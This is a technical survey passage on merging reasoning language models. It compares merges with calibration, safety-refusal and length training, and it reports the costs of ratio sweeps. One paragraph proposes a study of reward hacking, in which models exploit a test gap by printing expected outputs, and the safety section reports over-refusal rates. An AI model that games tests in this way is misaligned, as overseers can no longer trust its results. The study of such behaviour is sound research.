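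A merge of DeepScaleR, a mathematics specialist, and DeepCoder, a coding specialist, scored 15.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, although the parents had scored 32.9% and 36.6%. SAR-Merging raised this to 30.9%. Kejian Zhu and colleagues merged mathematics and code specialists trained from the same starting model on subsets of the datasets released with DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, and their merges scored above the starting model on code. Since the starting model was the same and the training data were similar, the difference in results must come from how, or for how long, the specialists were trained, or from how the teams tested them.

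The studies look less contradictory when we compare gains instead of whole scores. The next table shows how much of the specialists' gain each merge kept. For the mathematics pairs, the gain is the average of the two parents' gains on MATH. The table omits *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* because that paper gives no scores for the RL specialists' starting model.

| Parents | Plain average or task arithmetic | TIES | Method proposed for RL models |
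|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists, 1.5B (Kejian Zhu) | 66% | 87% | – |
| Four specialists, 7B (Kejian Zhu) | 39% | 79% | – |
| Three agents, 7B (Yuan) | 61% | 72% | 102% (RAM) |
| Mathematics pairs, 1.5B (Chenrui Wu) | 46–56% | 50–79% | 82–106% (SAR-Merging) |
| Mathematics pairs, 7B (Chenrui Wu) | none | none | none |

Apart from the 7B mathematics pairs, a plain merge kept between two fifths and two thirds of the gain, both in studies that say RL models merge well and in studies that say merging damages them. Both conclusions are fair, because the result is good compared with SFT specialists but the merge still loses at least a third of the gain.

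### What decides how much survives

Sparse weight changes don't reliably predict how well a model will merge. Kejian Zhu and colleagues found that about 20% of the weights changed noticeably in their RL models. The figures for DeepScaleR and DeepCoder were 23% and 30%, yet those models merged far worse. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce sparse changes either. In the GPG model, 53% of the weights changed, a larger share than in one of the SFT models in the same study.

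Rounding also accounts for part of the sparsity. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. If a weight changes by one such step in one of three parents, averaging reduces the change to a third of a step, and rounding then removes it. None of the studies tests this, but a developer could easily check it by saving the merge at higher precision.

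Right angles between task vectors explain little about whether reasoning gains survive a merge. Kejian Zhu and colleagues take them as a sign that skills can coexist, but Chenrui Wu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. In the earlier toy network that multiplies two weights, the parents' task vectors are at right angles, yet each parent's change alters the effect of the other's. Whether two changes clash depends on how the rest of the network uses them.

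Direct conflicts, where the parents move a weight in opposite directions, are a slightly better guide. In the 1.5B mathematics pairs, the plain-average merge scored 10.6 points below the parents' mean on MATH when 0.6% of the weights conflicted, and 12.8 and 16.9 points below it when 6% to 7% did. But cutting conflicts by a factor of ten didn't prevent most of the loss, and the mathematics and coding specialists merged very badly even though only 1.9% of their weights conflicted.

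Adding more parents increases dilution but doesn't always lower the score. Task arithmetic with only the coding and tool agents kept 41% of the gain on the coding and tool tests. When Yuan and colleagues added the memory agent, the merge kept 60% on the same tests. The memory agent's coding skill probably helped, and its training, combined with that of the other agents, may have improved tool use.

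The results of summing also suggest that dilution is only part of the problem. Summing four task vectors keeps each change at full size, while averaging reduces it to a quarter, but summing raised the share of the gain kept only from 66% to 71% at 1.5B and from 39% to 52% at 7B. A quarter of each change already provided much of the benefit, and the full changes caused more interference. TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts, did better than summing or averaging.

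Restoring diluted changes lowered the score when merging the 7B mathematics models. RAM keeps changes unique to one parent at full size, and its merge of MATH-RL and Oat-Zero scored 53.5% on MATH, almost 10 points below plain averaging. The two parents' changes seem to interfere with each other, so a merge needs to keep one or the other, or scale both down.

Model size has no consistent effect. With plain averaging, the RL specialists trained by Ren and colleagues lost less at larger sizes (7.6% at 3B, 6.2% at 8B and 1.7% at 24B). But in the other comparisons across sizes, 7B merges kept less of the gain than 1.5B merges.

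The mixing ratio probably matters more than any of this for a developer repairing one model. A two-parent merge at λ = 0.5 loses half of each parent's change. In merges between the Qwen3 instruct and thinking models, λ = 0.5 also kept only about half of the AIME gain, while λ = 0.8 kept all of it. The four studies mostly used fixed settings, and none tried a range of ratios for two parents, so a bad result at λ = 0.5 doesn't show that the pair would fail at λ = 0.8.

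### Moving reasoning from one model to another

A task vector can also carry reasoning into a closely related model that never had the training. Kejian Zhu and colleagues tested something very close to this by leaving one of the four task vectors out of their 1.5B sum. Comparing each incomplete sum with the full one shows what a vector adds to a model that already carries three others:

| Task vector | Gain when added to the starting model | Gain when added to the other three |
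|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Science | 16.9 points | 10.5 points |
| Logic | 13.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Code | 6.6 points | 5.3 points |

Between 62% and 80% of each gain carried over, which is strong evidence that these vectors contain skills that can be transferred between closely related models. Adding the mathematics, logic or code vector also lowered scores in the other subjects by an average of half a point to one point.

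The receiving models in this test differed from the original by only a few small RL task vectors. An instruct model with its own long post-training is much further from the original. A developer who wants to add reasoning to a safe instruct model should therefore expect smaller gains than these figures suggest, and should test refusals as well as mathematics.

### Gains and faults in the parents

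Interpolation weakens any gain or fault that only one parent has. Merging therefore works as a repair when the fault fades sooner than the gain.

Take a reasoning model that checks its work but also complies with harmful requests. Suppose the score for checking is +6 in the reasoning model and −2 in the other parent, while the score for complying is +2 and −6. If the scores change evenly with λ, the S-shaped curve gives these probabilities:

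| λ | Checks its work | Complies with a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 77% | 6% |

At λ = 0.6, the merge removes most of the compliance but little of the careful checking, only because training established the checking more firmly. If training had established the compliance more firmly, merging would remove the checking first and leave most of the compliance.

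The methods designed to save RL gains could make this kind of repair harder, because repair requires dilution, which RAM is designed to prevent. If a model's bad habit depends on weights that no other parent changed, RAM keeps the habit at full strength and RAM+ can enlarge those changes by up to 20%. SAR-Merging resolves conflicts using problems such as those in GSM8K, so it may discard a change that matters for refusals but doesn't help with mathematics. Developers should consider these methods when combining specialists that have no fault to remove, but should start with plain interpolation when trying to remove one.

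If both parents have the same fault, the merged model will mostly keep it. Two scores of +2 average to +2 at every λ, much as averaging reward models leaves their shared errors in place. In an ancestor merge, this applies to every fault the model had before its reasoning training. A possible exception is a bad habit that two RL runs learned through separate weights. In the 1.5B mathematics pairs, a skill that both parents had learned lost about half its strength after averaging. A bad habit might weaken in the same way, but the skill would probably weaken too.

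Merging usually preserves abilities that every parent has, but not always. Yuan and colleagues also merged three agents based on Llama-3.2-3B. The agents followed between 67.6% and 68.6% of IFEval's instructions, and the starting model followed 69.9%. The TIES merge followed only 58.8%, while the RAM and task arithmetic merges stayed close to the agents. A developer should therefore test ordinary abilities after a merge, even if the parents had no problems with them.

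The four studies measured skills and instruction-following, so they provide little evidence on whether merging removes habits that exploit a reward. The nearest evidence comes from WARP, where merging shortened the answers only when one of the policies had trained with a length penalty. You would expect this if merging can weaken a fault only when one parent lacks it, but length is an easy habit to change.

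Researchers could test this directly by training two models from one checkpoint on programming problems whose tests have a known gap, such as accepting a program that just prints the expected outputs. They would train a third model with the gap closed. Merging a model that exploits the gap with the third model at several values of λ would show whether the exploit disappears before the real programming skill, as measured by hidden tests. Merging the two models that exploit the gap would show whether a shared exploit survives.

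## What merging costs and how it compares with another training stage

A linear merge of two models takes about as much arithmetic as generating one or two tokens. The merge needs two multiplications and one addition per weight, and generating a token needs about two operations per weight. Most of the work is getting a suitable second parent model and finding a mixing ratio that works.

### Getting a second parent

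Using an ancestor requires no extra training if the developer saved the checkpoint and it has the missing behavior, but a sibling often has to be trained. In *Ada-R1*, Luo, He and colleagues (2025) made a short-answer parent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning a copy of it on 2,000 short solutions. They avoided existing short-answer models because these often use different prompt templates and have weights too far from the reasoning model's.

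If a developer has to train a parent model first, merging no longer saves a training stage, because the developer could train the reasoning model directly on the same examples. A separate parent still lets the developer adjust the strength of the repair after training and reuse the parent in other merges.

### Testing nine ratios

Suppose a developer tests λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 for the 4B Qwen3 pair. The answer lengths in the first three rows below are rough averages based on Taiqiang Wu and colleagues' results, and the length in the safety row is a guess.

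| Test | Answers per ratio | Tokens per answer | Tokens per ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 64 attempts per problem | 1,920 | 15,000 | 28.8 million |
| GPQA Diamond, 8 attempts per question | 1,584 | 6,000 | 9.5 million |
| IFEval, 1 attempt per prompt | 541 | 3,000 | 1.6 million |
| 313 harmful and 250 harmless requests | 563 | 1,500 | 0.8 million |
| Total | 4,608 | – | 40.8 million |

Testing nine ratios requires 41,472 answers, or about 367 million tokens. Measuring length and calibration adds very little to this, because the developer can count tokens in the same answers and measure confidence by how often the 64 attempts at a problem agree. If one GPU generates 5,000 tokens a second across many answers at once, the whole sweep takes about 20 hours.

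GRIP trains 74 ratios with reinforcement learning, sampling 512 answers in each of 750 steps. That makes 384,000 answers, nine times as many as in the sweep, or about 2 billion tokens if the answers average half the 10,240-token limit. The training took 336 GPU-hours, and the finished model still needs testing.

AIME accounts for 71% of the tokens in the sweep, so reducing the number of AIME attempts would save the most. A developer could start with eight attempts per AIME problem and one per GPQA question, then run the full tests on the best two ratios. This needs about 147 million tokens. With only 240 AIME answers, chance can shift a score by about three points, so the first round can rule out bad ratios but can't separate close ones.

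Small fine-tuning runs can take less compute than the sweep. For Qwen3-0.6B, *ThinkSafe* needed 0.45 hours to generate its data and 2.6 hours to train on two GPUs. Safety training with GRPO took 21.3 hours on the same model. A 4B model would take longer, and a developer would have to test the result of either method. But merging saves a lot of compute only compared with something like reinforcement learning, and it may save none compared with fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

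### Calibration training against merging

The most direct comparison for calibration comes from Yeom and colleagues, whose STaR models gained so little from merging. Their own method, EpiCaR, changes the training:

1. Sample several solutions to each mathematics problem and check the answers.
2. Fine-tune the model on the correct solutions, as STaR does.
3. In the same run, show it both correct and incorrect solutions, ask whether each is correct, and train it to answer "yes" or "no".
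4. Repeat the process twice with the new model.

The next table compares EpiCaR with the merged STaR models. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | ECE, STaR merged | ECE, EpiCaR | AUROC, STaR merged | AUROC, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.518 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.377 | 0.108 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
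| Llama-3-8B | 0.492 | 0.415 | 0.555 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.111 | 0.297 | 0.413 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.240 | 0.137 | 0.784 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.190 | 0.131 | 0.712 | 0.797 |

EpiCaR has lower calibration error than merging on four of the six models and higher AUROC on all six. It also solves slightly more problems on five. If anything, the comparison is biased toward merging, because Yeom and colleagues report merging results at the best of six ratios.

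The AUROC results are the stronger evidence for training. Merging changed STaR's AUROC by at most 0.027 in either direction, so it did little to improve how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling can't improve AUROC, because it keeps the confidence scores in the same order. It does lower EpiCaR's high calibration error on Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.297 to 0.079.

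The biggest drop in calibration error, on Llama-3-3B, came mostly from the model learning that it is usually wrong. After EpiCaR, it solved only 8.58% of the problems. Giving every answer 8.58% confidence would have produced a squared error of 0.078, lower than EpiCaR's 0.097. The AUROC also hardly changed, which means the model got little better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

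EpiCaR's calibration also doesn't transfer well. On GSM8K, which wasn't in its training data, EpiCaR had a higher AUROC than unmerged STaR for every model but a worse calibration error for four of the six. A developer would still need some labelled questions from the new task to set a temperature.

Merging the EpiCaR models lowered calibration error in three cases and raised it in the other three, so Yeom and colleagues' claim of a "significant synergy" between EpiCaR and merging is too strong.

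### Safety training without a merged baseline

Safety fine-tuning can restore refusals, but it often makes the model worse at reasoning. *ThinkSafe* compares several fine-tuning methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. SafeChain trains on reasoning and answers written by the full DeepSeek-R1. STAR-1 uses 1,000 selected examples in which a larger model reasons from written safety policies. ThinkSafe's own method uses refusals written by the model being trained.

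| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 0.4% | 67.68% |
| SafeChain | 44.5% | 1.6% | 64.07% |
| STAR-1 | 21.3% | 12.0% | 64.51% |
| ThinkSafe | 27.1% | 1.6% | 67.57% |

ThinkSafe halved the model's harmful answers and kept almost all of its average reasoning score across AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA. STAR-1 made the model safer still, but lowered that average by three points and caused the model to refuse one harmless request in eight.

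The source of the examples seems to matter a lot. When the team trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data from a distilled DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning average fell by 22.6 points. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned on long chains of thought, rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Its reasoning average fell from 57.8% to 40.7% after training on the original STAR-1 examples, and to 44.1% after training on the rewritten ones. With a dataset of curt refusals, the average after training was 18.5% for the original examples and 48.7% for the rewritten ones.

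STAR-1 training reduced reasoning performance far more here than in the ThinkSafe tests. Xie and colleagues updated every weight, while the ThinkSafe team trained small LoRA adapters. Some of the drop may also come from unfinished or badly formatted answers. After STAR-1 training, the model scored 11% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, and the tests limited responses to 5,000 tokens.

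Neither ThinkSafe nor Xie and colleagues include a merge in their main experiments. ThinkSafe includes five other fine-tuning methods and two that train on answers sampled as the model learns, while Xie and colleagues compare original and rewritten data. SafeMERGE still has the closest direct comparison. It found that merging in a safe sibling model worked better than mixing safety examples into the training data, but its models gave short answers.

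An indirect comparison suggests that training preserves math ability better than merging. The distilled 7B and 8B models scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 after ThinkSafe training than before, while ReasonAny's merged models solved about a third fewer AIME problems than the reasoning models they were made from. This is only weak evidence, because the models, safety data and test settings all differ.

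The missing test would be easy to run on s1.1-7B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be its starting model, gave safe responses to 82.8% of requests in three safety tests, compared with 38.3% for s1.1-7B. Researchers could average the two models at several values of λ and compare the results with the fine-tuned models. A merge with a reasoning average above 44.1% at the same level of safety would beat both versions of the STAR-1 training.

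### Length training against a plain average

For answer length, Luo and colleagues tested merging and training on the same models. One of the trained models used O1-Pruner, a method based on reinforcement learning. It first samples answers to measure the model's usual length and accuracy, then trains the model to write less without losing accuracy. Another used DPO, with the shortest sampled answer preferred to the longest. These are the 7B results, with average tokens in brackets:

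| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.3% (11,005) | 90.2% (3,534) | 88.9% (1,014) | 54.4% (7,492) | 35.7% (4,533) |
| Linear merge | 21.7% (9,079) | 79.4% (916) | 88.4% (236) | 41.2% (3,743) | 25.7% (1,734) |
| DPO | 35.8% (9,976) | 89.4% (2,334) | 86.0% (360) | 55.2% (5,309) | 35.6% (3,281) |
| O1-Pruner | 40.0% (9,353) | 92.4% (2,212) | 89.4% (377) | 55.3% (5,295) | 35.3% (3,259) |
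| Ada-R1 | 35.8% (8,426) | 90.2% (1,468) | 90.3% (260) | 52.4% (4,889) | 34.1% (1,647) |

On AIME, the merge and O1-Pruner produced answers of about the same length, but the merge solved little more than half as many problems. The merge was a good choice only for GSM8K's school math problems, where it nearly matched the original model's accuracy with less than a quarter of the tokens. At 1.5B parameters, O1-Pruner again beat the merge on all five tests, though its answers were longer.

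This is good evidence that length training beats one plain average, but not that it beats the best available merge. Luo and colleagues report only one linear merge at each size. Han Wu and colleagues' TIES merge of a related 7B pair had shortened answers by 53% with no loss of average accuracy, although the cap on answer length favored the merge.

### Merging first, then training the model to choose

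Ada-R1, the last row of the table, starts from the linear merge and trains it with DPO:

1. Sample 12 answers from the long-answer parent and 12 from the short-answer parent for each of 2,500 problems.
2. If the long-answer parent is right more often by a set margin, prefer its answers on that problem. Otherwise, prefer the short ones.
3. Within the preferred style, also prefer the shortest correct answer to the longest answers.
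4. Train the merged model on these preferences.

Training the merged model takes 60,000 sampled answers, not many more than the nine-ratio sweep. It brought the AIME score from 21.7% back up to 35.8% and the MATH500 score from 79.4% to 90.2%, while answers stayed much shorter than the original model's. Luo and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.65%, but that figure covers three of the five tests. Over all five, the average relative loss is about 2.6%.

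The training mainly taught the model when to reason at length. Luo and colleagues searched answers to a sample of competition problems for words such as "wait" and "recheck". These words appeared in 98% of the original model's answers, 6% of the merged model's and 28% of Ada-R1's. Ada-R1 used them more on harder problems. Its answers without them were right 96% of the time, compared with 81% for the merged model, which makes sense if Ada-R1 reserved the short style for problems it could solve that way.

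It isn't clear how much the merge contributed. It may help by giving the model both styles to choose from, or the training data may account for most of the result. The DPO model in the table started from the unmerged parent, but it also trained on simpler preferences. Training the unmerged parent on Ada-R1's preferences would separate the two effects.

### Merging to steady RLHF

A merge can also prepare a model for a training stage. In *Balanced Actor Initialization*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found two problems when they started RLHF from a distilled reasoning model. Answers became much shorter within the first few steps and never recovered, and the reward fell sharply before rising again. They attribute both problems to a mismatch between the habits the model learned by imitation and what the reward model scores highly.

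Their remedy is to average an instruct model and the reasoning model equally, then interpolate between that average and the pretrained base model, with λ as the average's share. They tested it on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.5 billion of its 25 billion parameters per token.

When RLHF started from the merged model with λ = 0.9, the resulting model averaged 55.2 across nine tests, compared with 51.5 when RLHF started from the reasoning model alone. More than half of this gain comes from ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts judged by Gemini, where the score was 35.9 with the merge and 16.0 without it. The average gain on the other eight tests is 1.7 points. The reasoning model had scored 34.6 on ArenaHard before any RLHF, so the merge mostly kept RLHF from lowering that score.

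The best ratio depends on what the developer wants. Every merge reduced or prevented the early collapse in answer length. Ratios near 0.5 also let answers keep getting longer during training. Chen Zheng and colleagues consider this healthier, but length is a doubtful sign of health because developers often want shorter answers. The ArenaHard score fell to 25.2 at λ = 0.5 and 11.5 at λ = 0.1.

Choosing λ takes much more compute here than in a sweep of finished models, because each candidate needs its own training run. The team used 64 GPUs. A run of 1,600 steps with 4,096 answers per step samples about 6.6 million answers, so testing nine ratios would take about 59 million. A developer with less compute would have to pick a ratio from a short run, which could show the early collapse but might miss differences in the final scores.

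At the other extreme, Saini and Pandey (2026) combined merging with training for $2.86 in *ThinkSwitch*. They had the Thinking version of Qwen3-4B answer 15 questions, removed the reasoning and fine-tuned the Instruct version on the answers. Then they used SLERP to merge the fine-tuned Instruct model with the Thinking model, and repeated the process. Out of 30 problems on AIME 2026, the Instruct model went from solving 10 to 20, and the Thinking model from 14 to 22.

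The Thinking model's low starting score is a reason for doubt. The model solved under half of these problems, although it scores about 80% on AIME 2025 when its answers can be long enough. The experiment ran on a single consumer GPU, so a tight limit on answer length may have cut off many attempts. If so, merging with the Instruct model could have raised the score just by making answers short enough to finish.

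### Merging in released models

Some developers have used merging in the post-training of models they released. While training Nemotron Nano 2, NVIDIA found that reasoning and chat ability traded off against each other. It used a method close to a rewarded soup, interpolating between two checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning, one strong in reasoning and the other in chat (*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, 2025).

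Hugging Face used an ancestor merge to repair a different fault in SmolLM3, its small open model. After preference training, the developers averaged several checkpoints, then mixed that average with an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts better. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* reports that the best mix, at λ = 0.9, recovered the base model's score on RULER, a test of long inputs, for texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

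Arcee AI also used merging to handle longer inputs. It combined merging with distillation and further training to extend AFM-4.5B's limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, according to its article *Extending AFM-4.5B to 64k Context Length*.

These cases show that developers trust merges enough to ship them. They are weak evidence that a merge can replace safety or calibration training, because none of the three merges was meant to repair refusals or confidence. The merges were also added to long training pipelines. NVIDIA's approach needed two reinforcement-trained checkpoints, so it used training compute to get a better balance.

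### What training can add

Interpolation can't leave the line between the parents, but training can move the weights in any direction that improves the result on its examples.

The difference matters most when neither parent behaves as the developer wants. Suppose someone asks about a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the parents give these scores to four possible responses:

| Response | Reasoning model | Safe model | Merge, λ = 0.5 |
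|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Give general safety advice | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Refuse | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Ask why the person wants to know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the parents' scores average evenly, the merge's highest-scoring response is general safety advice, which was not the top response for either parent. So a merge can produce a response that neither parent usually would, but only if it already scores fairly high in the parents. No value of λ between 0 and 1 makes asking a question the highest-scoring response, though training on a few hundred examples might.

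Training also has limits, which depend on where the examples come from. *ThinkSafe* can only reinforce refusals that the model can write when told to refuse, so it may fail on a model that never had safety training, as an ancestor merge would. STAR-1 avoids this limit by taking its examples from a larger model, but the student loses some reasoning ability when it learns to imitate them.
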